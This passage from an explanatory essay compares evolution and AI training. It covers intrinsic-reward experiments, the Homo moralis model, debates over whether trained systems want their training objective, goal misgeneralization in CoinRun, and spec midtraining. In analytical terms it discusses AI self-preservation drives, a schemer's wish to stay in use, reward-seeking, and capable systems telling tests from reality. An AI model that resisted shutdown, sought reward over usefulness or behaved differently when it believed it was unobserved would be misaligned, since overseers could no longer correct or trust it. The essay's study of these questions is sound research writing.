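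In their first experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by 1 for each step on which it is not hungry, and water adds nothing. But a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink the thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 on each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 internal rewards and let each agent learn for itself where the food and water were. The best reward was this one:

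| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent spends most of its life in the top row, where thirst lowers its reward by 0.04. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, and the size of the penalty mattered a good deal, because agents penalised too heavily drank so often that they ate too little. In the bottom row, the agent gets more for a full stomach when it is thirsty than when it is not. This looks perverse, but the combination is rare, so its value probably makes little difference to fitness.

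An agent could learn from experience that water helps it eat, and drink only to get food. The winning reward makes thirst bad in itself, so the agent would still have a reason to drink if thirst stopped interfering with meals. Sober and Wilson used much the same reliability argument, without measurements, to favour a direct concern for offspring in parental care.

A second experiment put food in two boxes. To eat, the agent has to open a closed box and take the food on the very next step, before it escapes. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, report the best of 54,000 rewards for this world. It gave between 0.3 and 0.7 for eating and 0.1 or 0.2 for opening a box while hungry, although opening boxes adds nothing to fitness. In another version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. Agents with the best reward opened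 them anyway and were ready when the food arrived. Agents with the best fitness-based reward only then began to learn that opening a box leads to food. Some other rewards made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents spent too little time eating.

Psychologists call play and exploration "intrinsically motivated" because animals engage in them without any further payoff. Singh and colleagues conclude that no sharp line separates such motives from hunger. Eating is more directly tied to reproductive success than play is, but both only predict it.

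Singh and colleagues tested candidate rewards one after another rather than simulating evolution with mutation and inheritance, so their results show what selection would favour if all the candidates were available. Sober and Wilson's argument needed the same assumption about availability. *R* is the standard by which the agent learns during its own life, so it relates to the agent's learned goal as a training objective does. The learned goal can therefore differ from *R*, just as *R* can differ from *F*.

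### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

The second gap is small for an agent that plans, because the agent works out which actions will bring it the most *R* and takes them. Singh and colleagues put such an agent in a world of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. The agent can't see the worm until it gets there, and it can't remember which corridors it has just checked. Once it eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Besides a reward for eating, the agent could have a reward for novelty, 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same place. The table gives the average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

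| Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 0 (moves at random) | 60.5 |
| 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent whose only goal is to get worms does far worse than one with no goal. After finding a worm in one place, it expects to find more there and usually gets stuck. The best agent's main goal is to do what it hasn't done lately, which keeps it moving from corridor to corridor.

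*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) examines when such rewards help. Over 200,000 steps, the same worm-hunting agent ate about 745 worms per 10,000 steps with the best reward, while an agent that could keep track of the places it had already checked ate about 1,153. Rewarding novelty therefore made up for some but not all of the missing memory.

Another experiment tested foresight by letting the agent see the worm and varying how many steps ahead it could plan. An agent that planned zero steps ahead moved at random whatever its reward. The worm was never more than eight steps away, so an agent that planned eight steps ahead did as well as possible when rewarded only for eating. Between these extremes, a reward for novelty helped a lot, sometimes as much as planning two steps further.

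Agents with other limits did best with other rewards. One agent could not tell two squares in a dark room apart, so its plans for crossing the room kept failing. When rewarded only for eating, it went in and out of the same door, expecting to come out on the other side. The best reward penalised it for being in places where its predictions had been wrong, so it walked around the room and ate more than six times as much. Sorg and colleagues also tested a learning program that swings a two-jointed arm until the tip rises above a line. The criterion was to do this 50 times in as few steps as possible, and the program learned faster when its reward was mainly the height of the tip.

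Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with no limits gains nothing from a reward other than the criterion. Singh and colleagues similarly say that a simple reward for fitness would have been enough for their box-opening agents if they had a long enough life, an unchanging world and a learning method that always finds the best behaviour eventually. They also quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argued in 2006 that an agent that fully understands how the world works does best by wanting as many descendants as possible, but that an agent without this understanding does better if it also values intermediate things like food and sex.

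Designers of AI systems can use this result too. Sorg, Singh and Lewis start *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* from the finding that a designer whose agent has limited abilities can benefit from giving it goals other than the designer's own. The designer creates this mismatch deliberately and knows what *R* is, but when selection produces the internal standard, nobody has written it down.

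### When the standard itself evolves

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, let the internal standard evolve in a simulated world. Each organism inherited two neural networks. The evaluation network rated the organism's current situation and stayed the same for life. The action network selected the organism's behaviour, and it learned during life to bring about situations that the evaluation network rated highly. Nobody specified which situations were good. Organisms survived and reproduced or died, and those with misleading evaluations tended to learn bad habits. Populations that both evolved and learned lasted to the end of the simulation more often than populations that did only one.

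Under this arrangement, an evaluation can also be wrong without harming the organism. If an organism's inborn action network already makes it flee from predators, it will be safe even if its evaluation network rates the sight of a predator as pleasant, so selection has little effect on that rating. The rating would matter only if the organism lost the reflex and had to learn to flee.

Neither of these projects was meant to explain concern for others. According to *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), natural selection and reinforcement learning both drift from cooperation to defection unless there is an additional mechanism.

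*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) adds two such mechanisms to a simulation. Agents play in groups of five, drawn from a population of 50, and earn a point for each apple they collect. In the game Cleanup, apples grow only if some agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby, so picking too many ruins the orchard. An agent's total reward is its own points plus an internal reward, which a small *reward network* calculates from how much each player has recently received. The agent learns from this total during its life, and the reward network evolves over many lives.

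| Who plays with whom | Reward network | What selection on it favoured | Group's total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | None | – | About 0 in Cleanup, 400 in Harvest |
| Random groups | One for each agent | That agent's own points | No better in Cleanup, somewhat better in Harvest |
| Cooperators with cooperators | None | – | No better in either |
| Cooperators with cooperators | One for each agent | That agent's own points | Very high in both |
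| Random groups | One shared by all five players | The group's total points | Very high in both |

In the last row, selection acted on two levels. The networks that chose the agents' moves spread according to the points their own agent earned, and the reward networks according to the points the whole group earned. The agents then picked apples more slowly in Harvest, leaving enough for the orchard to recover, and shared them much more equally.

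Wang and colleagues examined the reward networks that evolved in two games. In Cleanup, agents found it rewarding when other agents received points. In Harvest, the network had two parts with opposite signs, which the researchers interpret as a more complicated preference that also discouraged others from taking too many apples. In both games, these networks spread because groups that used them scored more points, yet the agents came to find different things rewarding. To predict what the agents would find rewarding, someone would have needed to know the game as well as the selection criterion. Some of the networks' weights were also arbitrary, because companions changed at random and it made little difference how much weight the network gave to the player in any particular position.

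The experiment does not show whether the mother is altruistic or hedonistic, because an egoist can say that each agent is only learning to raise a signal inside itself. Unlike real animals, the agents also had perfect information about what everyone else received. The simulation does show that selection for a group's success can produce individuals whose reward depends on how others are doing without being equal to the group's total.

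### A model in which selection picks out one preference

The agents in all these simulations were learners with narrow abilities. The economists Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, instead assume rational agents, and their model makes a precise prediction about what such agents will want.

Suppose people meet in pairs, and each chooses how to act. Let π(*x*, *y*) be the fitness that someone gets by doing *x* when her partner does *y*. Let *k* be the degree to which like meets like, a number from 0 to 1. It measures how much more likely the bearer of a rare preference is than other people to have a partner with the same preference. For full siblings who inherit their preferences it is 1/2, like relatedness in Hamilton's rule. Selection then favours people who choose *x* to maximise

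(1 − *k*)π(*x*, *y*) + *k*π(*x*, *x*)

The first part is her own fitness, given what her partner does. The second is the fitness she would have if her partner acted as she does. Alger and Weibull see the second part as a moral concern, because it favours doing what would be right if everyone did it. They call people with this mixture *homo moralis*. At *k* = 0 she is the selfish agent of economics textbooks, and at *k* = 1 she follows a version of Kant's rule.

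The model assumes that both partners face the same choices and payoffs and can't see each other's preferences. In the model, people act to satisfy their preferences as well as possible, given how others usually act. It also assumes that children inherit preferences, which spread according to the fitness they bring, and that any continuous preference may turn up as a variant.

To see why the result holds, suppose everyone does *y* and a few newcomers do *x*. A newcomer meets another newcomer with probability *k* and an ordinary member with probability 1 − *k*, so her average fitness is (1 − *k*)π(*x*, *y*) + *k*π(*x*, *x*). *Homo moralis* maximises this quantity. If the ordinary members are *homo moralis*, *y* is therefore a best choice, and newcomers who do anything else can do no better. If *y* is the only best choice, they do worse and die out. The argument would fail if people could read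 each other's preferences, because ordinary members might then treat newcomers differently.

In this argument, the newcomers' fitness depends only on what they do, whatever their reasons. Suppose that giving a sister *x* portions of food lowers the giver's fitness by *x*² and raises the sister's by 8*x*, so π(*x*, *y*) = 8*y* − *x*². With *k* = 1/2, *homo moralis* maximises 4*y* + 4*x* − *x*², so she gives two portions. An ordinary altruist who cares half as much about her sister's fitness as about her own also gives two, because she weighs 4*x* against *x*². So does a woman who cares about nobody but feels uneasy unless she has given exactly two. All three have the same fitness, so selection has no effect on which of them becomes common.

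Alger and Weibull (2016) extend the model to groups of any finite size and state this limit exactly: the preferences they show to be unstable are those that result in *other behaviours*. The theorem therefore tells us what people will do in the situations that shaped them, and it narrows their preferences to those that would lead to it. (Inferring preferences from behaviour runs into the same limit.)

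The three women can respond differently to a new situation. Suppose a fire is worth 6 to each sister, tending it costs 2, and one person is enough. Each woman's sister is already tending it. For the altruist, helping is worth 4 + ½ × 4 = 6 and resting is worth 6 + ½ × 4 = 8, so she rests. For *Homo moralis*, helping is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 4 = 4 and resting is worth ½ × 6 + ½ × 0 = 3, since there would be no fire if both rested. She therefore helps, even though her help isn't needed. The third woman's unease is about food, so it gives her no reason to help or to rest. If their ancestors had shared food but never kept fires, selection would not have favoured any of these responses over the others.

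The theorem also depends on what sets *k*. In *Assortativity evolving from social dilemmas*, Nax and Rigos (2015) let the matching process evolve too and found that it tends to end with either individuals meeting only their own type or purely random meetings. An intermediate value of *k*, and so an intermediate degree of morality, needs something like kinship to maintain it. In *Heterogeneous evolutionary stable population under assortative matching*, Ayoubi and Thurm (2017) considered populations with several preferences, which can coexist if they earn equal payoffs.

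### When the criterion predicts the goal

The apparent conflict between Alger and Weibull's result and Sorg and colleagues' experiments comes from their different assumptions. Alger and Weibull's agents are rational and know the payoffs, so they have no limitations that an internal reward could compensate for. In their model, any preference can also arise as a variant, including the one that matches a rare newcomer's average fitness. Selection can then favour a goal that is, in effect, a copy of the criterion.

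The berry and tool example can show what happens between these extremes. Suppose the tool is broken in some worlds, and only an agent that looks two steps ahead can tell. An agent that picks up a broken tool still has time to eat one berry. The table gives the average fitness of four agents.

| Agent | Tool always works | Tool works in half of all worlds | Tool works in one world in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
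| Looks one step ahead, rewarded for fitness only | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Looks one step ahead, extra reward of 2 for the tool | 10 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| Looks two steps ahead, rewarded for fitness only | 10 | 6 | 2.8 |
| Looks two steps ahead, extra reward of 2 for the tool | 10 | 5.5 | 1.9 |

If no agent can look two steps ahead, wanting tools is the best goal in the first two columns. In the third, broken tools are so common that wanting to eat berries is slightly better. With foresight, an agent rewarded for fitness does as well as any other, but when the tool always works, the last three agents tie, so we can't infer from their success whether an agent wants tools or fitness. The agent that wants fitness beats all the others only when it has foresight and tools vary in whether they work, and even then selection can favour such an agent only if one exists.

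The variation has to affect the link between the stand-in and fitness. In Singh and colleagues' second experiment, the boxes were in different places in different worlds, but the agent always had to open one to get food, so the best reward function also rewarded opening boxes. The agent's own weaknesses also stay the same in every world. A forgetful animal would benefit from curiosity almost anywhere, so more varied surroundings would not remove this difference between its goal and the criterion. Designers cannot count on building agents without such weaknesses because, as *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* points out, all reinforcement-learning agents are in practice limited in their computing power, representations or data.

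Foresight also makes the goal harder to predict. Imagine a fifth agent that looks two steps ahead and cares only about staying alive as long as possible afterwards, which requires as much food as it can get. It picks up the tool where the tool works and eats berries where it doesn't, so it scores 10, 6 and 2.8, the same as the agent that wants fitness for its own sake. An agent that saw only one step ahead could not act on this aim. Selection for fitness would favour the two far-sighted agents equally as long as more food meant a longer life.

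## What does human evolution tell us about the goals of trained AI systems?

Humans are the best-known agents whose goals differ from the criterion that selected them. Natural selection favoured our ancestors' traits for passing on gene copies, yet hardly anyone thinks about gene copies when choosing a partner or a meal. Some AI researchers treat this as a warning about trained systems. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

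1. Natural selection favoured human dispositions for their effect on inclusive fitness.
2. Humans do not want inclusive fitness as such.
3. Training an AI system resembles natural selection, because both keep whatever did well by some standard.
4. So a trained system may not want what its training objective measures.

The word "may" makes the conclusion fairly weak. The first two premises describe one case in which selection by a standard produced agents that do not want to meet it, which is enough to refute the claim that training for X must produce a system that wants X. The stronger conclusion that a trained system *probably* won't want its objective, or will want something its developers could not foresee, requires that whatever separated human goals from fitness also be at work in training. Most of the dispute is about whether it is.

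Neither conclusion refutes the view that a disposition's origin determines its goal. If selection for finding energy-rich food always produced a liking for sweetness, we could work out from the history that the goal was sweetness rather than fitness.

### Sweet taste and contraception

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who helped found evolutionary psychology, stated the second premise in general terms in the early 1990s, when they held that organisms carry out adaptations instead of pursuing fitness. An adaptation is a mechanism that spread because it raised fitness in ancestral conditions. A liking for sweetness led our ancestors to ripe fruit, and it works the same way now when the sweetness comes from a calorie-free sweetener.

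Evan Hubinger and four colleagues applied the idea to machine learning in 2019, in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. They worried that training could produce a system that itself searches for ways to reach an objective, and that this objective might match the training objective only in the situations met during training. Humans were their example from nature because people make plans to get what they want, while plants, which evolution selected by the same standard, only follow built-in responses.

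Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that selection produces surprising preferences. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their reasons are that chance affects which traits appear and that selection shapes motives only indirectly, through behaviour. People who enjoyed sugar found more energy, so the enjoyment spread. Once people had enough control over their surroundings, they made sucralose, which satisfies the taste but provides no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI with much more power than it had in training to satisfy its own preferences in equally unexpected ways, perhaps with something as unlike human flourishing as sucralose is unlike sugar.

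Sucralose is an unclear example because many people who choose it already get more energy than they need, so someone who wanted inclusive fitness might choose it too. Contraception is better evidence for the second premise, though delaying a birth can also help the children a couple already have. The strongest evidence is that people pass up opportunities to have more descendants. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him, but few men do.

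In a January 2026 comment on *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Falk Lieder disputes the book's claim that hardly anyone could have foreseen the human taste for ice cream, sucralose and contraception. Whether these tastes were foreseeable depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who knew only that selection favoured finding energy could not have predicted the taste for sucralose, but someone who also knew the proximate mechanism, namely that human tongues detect sweetness and people enjoy it, could have predicted that people would like anything sweet.

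### The genome and the network

Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) rejects the third premise. The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when the abilities of AI systems suddenly outrun the methods for controlling them. Pope points out that natural selection acts on genomes. A genome builds a brain, including the circuits that determine what feels rewarding, and the brain then learns for a lifetime. What it learned is lost at death, except for what culture has passed on. A brain that makes two adjustments a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion of them between one round of selection and the next.

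*Gradient descent*, the usual method for training neural networks, has no such middle stage. It adjusts the network's numbers directly, a little at a time.

| | Natural selection | Learning in one human life | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | How common each gene variant is | Connections in the brain | The network's adjustable numbers |
| The standard | Inclusive fitness | Inherited reward circuits, and errors in prediction | The training objective |
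| Who chose the standard | Nobody | Nobody; selection shaped it | The developers |
| How often changes occur | Once a generation | Perhaps twice a second | After each batch of examples |

Pope finds it unsurprising that human values differ from fitness, given this arrangement of one learning process inside another. He argues that to repeat the human result, a developer would have to build a learner whose own standard of success did not include what people value, give it about a billion times more learning than the outer process, and leave it unsupervised. He compares using evolution as evidence to worrying that all cars explode because one manufacturer used landmines as hubcaps.

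Pope's *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* adds that ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness. They couldn't want fitness itself without the concept, so learning had no such desire to reinforce. A language model, by contrast, has usually read a great deal about what its developers want. It could therefore have the right goal, though people who study biology today learn what inclusive fitness is and very rarely start to want it.

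The simulations by Singh and colleagues help in assessing Pope's objection. In them, fitness *F* selected an inherited reward *R*, and the agent then learned to get *R*. In humans, then, a goal can depart from fitness either between *F* and *R* or between *R* and what the person learns to want. Our taste for sweetness is a departure of the first kind, because our reward circuits respond to sweetness, and a child who learns to love ice cream has learned to love what those circuits reward. So it is little evidence about whether a learner comes to want what its own reward favours, which is the subject of the argument's conclusion.

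Yudkowsky and Soares have a good reply, because AI training has its own version of the first gap. Developers cannot measure helpfulness directly, so they reward something they can measure, such as people's approval of an answer. Approval is a proxy for helpfulness, roughly as sweetness is a proxy for energy. But developers can notice the mismatch and change what they reward within weeks, while natural selection needs many generations and a suitable mutation.

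People also disagree about how much of human motivation comes from learning during life. Replying to a question in CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), the AI researcher Steven Byrnes says it is basically correct that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm. He adds that another school of thought, which includes Steven Pinker, Tooby and Cosmides, gives such learning a smaller role, and that Yudkowsky and Soares seem closer to that school. If the genome builds in most of our motives directly, evolution looks more like a process that trains a mind. The human genome cannot build in everything, because it has room for about a billion bits and a full list of the connections in the cortex would need at least a million times as many. But a few crude motives might need very little space, so we can't tell from these figures whether our motives are innate.

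*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects to the landmine comparison on more general grounds. If knowing the mechanism behind an event made it useless as evidence about anything with a different mechanism, we would have to discard nearly every argument from past cases. The comparison holds if the two levels of learning are the only thing that separated human goals from fitness, but there is at least one other candidate. In the ancestral diet, sweetness and energy usually occurred together, so a mechanism that tracked either would have done well. The same thing can happen to a network trained directly on examples in which two features always coincide. We need experiments on networks to find out how often it does, and Pope is right that evolution adds little on that question.

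### What reward does to a system

Alex Turner, another AI researcher, argued in 2022 that we should stop thinking of reward as what a trained system is after. His main target was the assumption that reinforcement learning produces systems that seek reward by definition. One simple method of this kind changes a network as follows:

*θ* ← *θ* + *ηR* ∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*)

Here *θ* is the network's adjustable numbers, *R* is the reward, and *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the network takes action *a* in situation *s*. The last factor, ∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*), points in the direction of change that raises this probability fastest, and *η* sets the size of the step. Suppose a program has one adjustable number, *z*, and shares its food with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>). If *z* starts at 0, the chance of sharing starts at 50%. Suppose the program then shares once, with *η* set to 1. A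 reward of 1 would raise *z* to 0.5 and the chance of sharing to about 62%. A reward of 2 would raise the chance to about 73%, and a reward of 0 would leave it at 50%.

In each case the reward only determines how much the program changes. Nothing in the formula gives the program a desire for reward. Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Pressing the button strengthens whatever led the robot to the bin, such as a tendency to grab rubbish when it sees some. If the robot later discovers what the button does, and it wants the rubbish cleared away, it has a reason not to press the button itself, because doing so would gradually turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the rubbish on the floor.

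Turner rejects the argument that trained systems will want reward because training selects systems that get a lot of it, and those that want it should get the most. He replies that the same reasoning would show that humans want inclusive fitness. He adds that selection for reward is equally selection for anything that always accompanies it. If a system gets reward only for reaching the only red object around, training favours reaching red things just as strongly as getting reward. Turner thus uses the first two premises of the evolution argument himself to reach the weak conclusion. He and Yudkowsky agree that trained systems need not want their reward, but disagree about whether that should frighten anyone.

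Turner originally thought that a system would develop other motives before it knew anything about reward, as children love their friends long before they hear of dopamine. But a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so it may already have thoughts about getting reward that training can strengthen. In 2025 he considered reward-seeking more likely than he had in 2022, though he still did not expect ordinary training to produce a system that mainly pursues reward. He also limited the original argument to methods that adjust behaviour directly, like the one above. Critics reply that people, and any capable AI, also plan ahead using predictions of what will be rewarding, which brings reward much closer to being a goal.

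Most developers would be glad if a system did not want its reward. They reward a chatbot's answers to make it useful, and a chatbot that cared only about the score might try to get it without being useful. So the conclusion of the evolution argument, that a system may not want what its training objective measures, can be good news if the system wants what its developers intended. We can't make the same comparison in evolution, because natural selection intends nothing.

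### Childhood as a comparison

If one brain's learning resembles training more than evolution does, then perhaps we should study how people acquire values as they grow up, as Pope recommends. He also argues that a child born today and one born 50,000 years ago are separate learners who start out much the same but learn from different surroundings, so it isn't surprising that they end up wanting different things. He therefore rejects the usual description of ancestral and modern humans as one system trained in one environment and then used in another.

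This is right about anyone who grew up with ice cream. It is less convincing about the contraceptive pill, which went on sale in the United States in 1960. Many women first took it as adults, after their desires about sex and family size had formed without it. They went on learning, but their case is much closer to that of a trained system encountering something new.

The comparison with childhood also has a weakness, because evolution explains why upbringing works on children. A reply in the comments on *My objections* points out that humans can acquire many different values and follow some strategy for learning from their parents and surroundings which ones to adopt. Children inherit this strategy, much as Sripada supposes that we inherit a mechanism for taking up local norms. A network without it could learn something quite different from the same upbringing, so an AI may not become kind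 just because its developers "raise" it kindly, though people often hope it will.

Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares's book have also listed tools that AI developers have and natural selection lacked. Developers can test a system in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to expose its faults. They can adjust an individual mind instead of choosing among random variants, look inside it to some extent, and train it away from seeking power. After the book appeared in 2025, a defender answered that the analogy was only meant to show that training and preferences are related in complicated ways. To reach the book's conclusion, Yudkowsky and Soares also need to show that some of these complications are hard to detect or correct, perhaps because they appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built other AIs. Another defender argued that nobody can test how a system would act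 with enormous power, since a capable system would not believe the test was real.

That defence makes the argument more plausible, but it also makes the analogy less important. We cannot learn from human history whether interpretability tools will find a misplaced goal. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the optimist, Simplicia, objects that we train deep learning systems for very specific tasks all the time and get systems that do them. Her examples are evidence about how systems behave in familiar conditions. The pessimist can accept that evidence, but it does not help settle their disagreement about how systems will behave in unfamiliar conditions.

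### Is concern for strangers a failure?

With sweet taste and contraception, people satisfy their own desires in ways that reduce their fitness. With the moral sense, they can also reduce their own fitness by helping others. Suppose a descendant of the forager sees photographs of famine victims on another continent and sends money to these strangers, who will never repay her. Later, she nurses an injured wild bird when nobody is around. Has she failed to adopt the goal that selection favoured, or has she adopted something very close to it?

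The evolutionary accounts of helping name different benefits, so the answer varies. The table asks whether each act meets the standard on the left.

| What selection is said to have favoured | Giving openly to the famine appeal | Giving to it secretly | Nursing the bird unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own inclusive fitness | Perhaps, if it wins her friends | No | No |
| Being chosen as a partner | Yes | No | No |
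| Helping members of her band | No | No | No |
| Helping anyone she sees in need | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If nearly everyone her ancestors saw in need belonged to their own band, the last two rows describe the same ancestral behaviour. Someone who takes the third row as the objective will say her concern went wrong when photographs began to show distant strangers. Someone who takes the fourth will say it works perfectly and now has more to respond to. The two agree about what happened in the past and how she behaves now.

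*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* applies the first row's standard to the whole species and argues that evolution succeeded by its own measure, because the human population has grown enormously. But population growth is a result, and people who wanted only food, sex and company could have produced it too. The same standard would give the opposite verdict if applied to birth rates in the richest countries, where couples now have too few children to replace themselves.

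Human moral concern seems to have spread outwards as human power grew, and some people find this reassuring. But we approve of the change because we judge it by the same values that spread. A designer who had wanted an agent to look after one band would be dismayed to find it giving the band's food to strangers, even out of kindness. Similarly, an AI system trained to help its users might come to care just as much about the characters in their stories.

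A trained system also has several quantities that could be called its objective. A chatbot trained on people's ratings has a numerical score, which estimates the raters' approval, which in turn stands in for the user's benefit. Suppose it tells a user that his business plan will fail, and he dislikes the answer, as the rater would have. The chatbot has failed if its objective is the score, but succeeded if its objective is the user's benefit. *Goal misgeneralization* is the usual name for cases in which a system keeps its skills in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Developers can settle which quantity matters by saying what they intended. Nobody can do that for the forager's descendant, so the facts of her evolution aren't enough to show that her generosity is a misgeneralization.

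### Do evolved beings have to be self-interested?

One proposal for aligning AI, published on the AI Alignment Forum, is to tell future systems that "human values" means the values humans evolved, and to have them learn the details from evolutionary psychology. Its author argues that anything that evolved will have a survival instinct and interests of its own, so we can at best make it an ally. A being that cared only for the good of an unrelated species, and not at all for its own, would never be stable under natural selection. But developers can build a system that values our well-being and treats its own as a means to ours. The author compares such a system to the cow in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that wants to be eaten and says so.

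Hamilton's rule supports part of this. When *r* is 0, *rb* cannot exceed any positive cost, so a tendency to help unrelated creatures for nothing in return will not spread through kin selection. But the rule limits only behaviour and its effects. Concluding that the creatures' *goals* are self-interested requires inferring motive from benefit, the inference that failed for Trivers's reciprocal helpers. A mother may want her daughter to live for its own sake, and a honeybee that dies after stinging an intruder is hardly protecting itself. Both kinds of behaviour could spread because of their effect on gene copies.

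The claim about serving another species also depends on who decides which animals reproduce. Suppose a dog has 2 fewer puppies because of its devotion to its owner, but the owner, who likes devoted dogs, breeds from it and so gives it 5 more. Devotion brings a net gain of 3 puppies and spreads. The dog needs to eat and stay out of danger, but it could do both for the owner's sake. The author says that domestication does not go this far. That may be true of every dog so far, but the theory of selection allows for a dog that does.

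The other half of the argument is only that trained systems *need not* have self-interest, so they may still have it. The author accepts that language models pick up a drive to survive from the human writing they imitate, and that reinforcement learning may strengthen it, since staying in operation helps with almost any task. A schemer's wish to stay in use would even be the reason it did well in training.

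An animal with no tendency to preserve itself would usually die before it had young, so we can expect self-preserving behaviour in nearly everything that evolved in the wild. A trained network has not gone through this selection. Learning that an agent evolved should therefore still raise our estimate that it will protect itself, but it doesn't tell us whether the agent values self-preservation as an end in itself.

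### Dogs, foxes and breeding for tameness

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, compares AI training to dog breeding. Breeders, like AI developers, choose both what to select for and the environment in which selection happens, whereas no one chooses either in natural selection. People wanted dogs that got along with them, and they largely succeeded in breeding them. Compared with wolves, dogs have lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol and respond strongly to human faces with oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked.

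The essay argues that gradient descent should do even better than breeding. A breeder has to wait for a useful variant to appear, while gradient descent adjusts every number in the network to improve performance on the training objective. A language model can also describe at length what people want from a companion, a concept that no dog genome contains. The essay concedes that having the concept does not guarantee acting on it, and it doubts that a superintelligent dog would be safe, since such a dog might replace us with owners who never tired of playing with it.

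That last worry comes from the same uncertainty about motive. In 1959 Soviet geneticists began to breed silver foxes for tameness, choosing parents by how they reacted to people. A fox may score well because it is less afraid or because it enjoys human company. The breeders would choose it in either case, but only the second motive gives it a reason to seek people out when no food is on offer. Breeding can also have narrow results. Muir's hens fought less in their crowded home cages but did not become peaceful in general.

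Dogs have also lived under close supervision by owners who could refuse to breed any animal that bit. Their behaviour is good evidence that selection by people can produce gentleness under those conditions, but much weaker evidence about how an animal would behave if it had more power than its owner, because no dog has ever been in that position.

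## When training data fit several goals, which one does a model learn?

Breeders cannot find out how a dog would behave if it had more power than its owner. Researchers who train networks, however, can choose training data that fit two goals equally well, then put the network in a new situation where those goals call for different actions. In effect, they can fill in the columns of the forager's table by experiment.

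### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on many different levels but always put the coin at the far right. An agent whose goal was the coin would therefore have earned the same reward as one whose goal was the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end.

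An agent that runs to the right will touch some coins by accident, so the number it collects is hard to interpret without a comparison. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. That small lead may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some levels. When just 2% of levels were like this, the agents missed the coin far less often, and raising the percentage reduced misses further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication at DeepMind in which the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of each training level. That was enough for the agents to collect the coin wherever it was.

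Such small changes can have a large effect because running for the coin and running for the end earn the same reward when the coin is at the end. The rewards differ only in the altered levels, and in all of those running for the coin earns more.

Without the altered levels, the reward cannot explain why the agents learned to run to the right. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn stand-in goals that are easier to learn than the intended one, for instance because they depend on simpler features. In another of their experiments, an agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When later given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Both "go to lines" and "go to yellow things" fit the training perfectly, so the preference for colour over shape must have come from the network and the way it learns.

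A stand-in sometimes survives even when it no longer fits the training perfectly. Agents that learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept heading for the corner after the researchers scattered the cheese over a small region around it. They relied less on the corner only when the region was quite large. In a third game, agents earned a reward for opening chests with keys, which were scarce. When keys became plentiful, they collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. Like the box-opening agents of Singh and colleagues, they pursued something that had been useful as a means.

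### Two reasons for liking cream cheese

These agents learned only from reward. A language model also learns from text, so its developers can try to give it a reason for the behaviour they are training. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, producing a *base model*. In *fine-tuning*, developers train it on examples of how an assistant should answer. *Midtraining* is an optional stage between the two, in which the model learns to predict the words of documents that developers chose or wrote for a purpose.

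In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used this extra stage to give two models different reasons for the same preferences. (A *model spec* is a developer's document describing how its model should behave.) Their fine-tuning examples were conversations in which the assistant expressed tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. An assistant might have these tastes because it likes affordable things, likes American things, or just likes those cheeses.

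Li and colleagues wrote a spec for each of the first two reasons and used each spec to generate a large set of product reviews, surveys, forum threads and other documents about Llama, the assistant that the models were going to become. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small base model from Meta, on the first set and another copy on the second. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on the cheese conversations.

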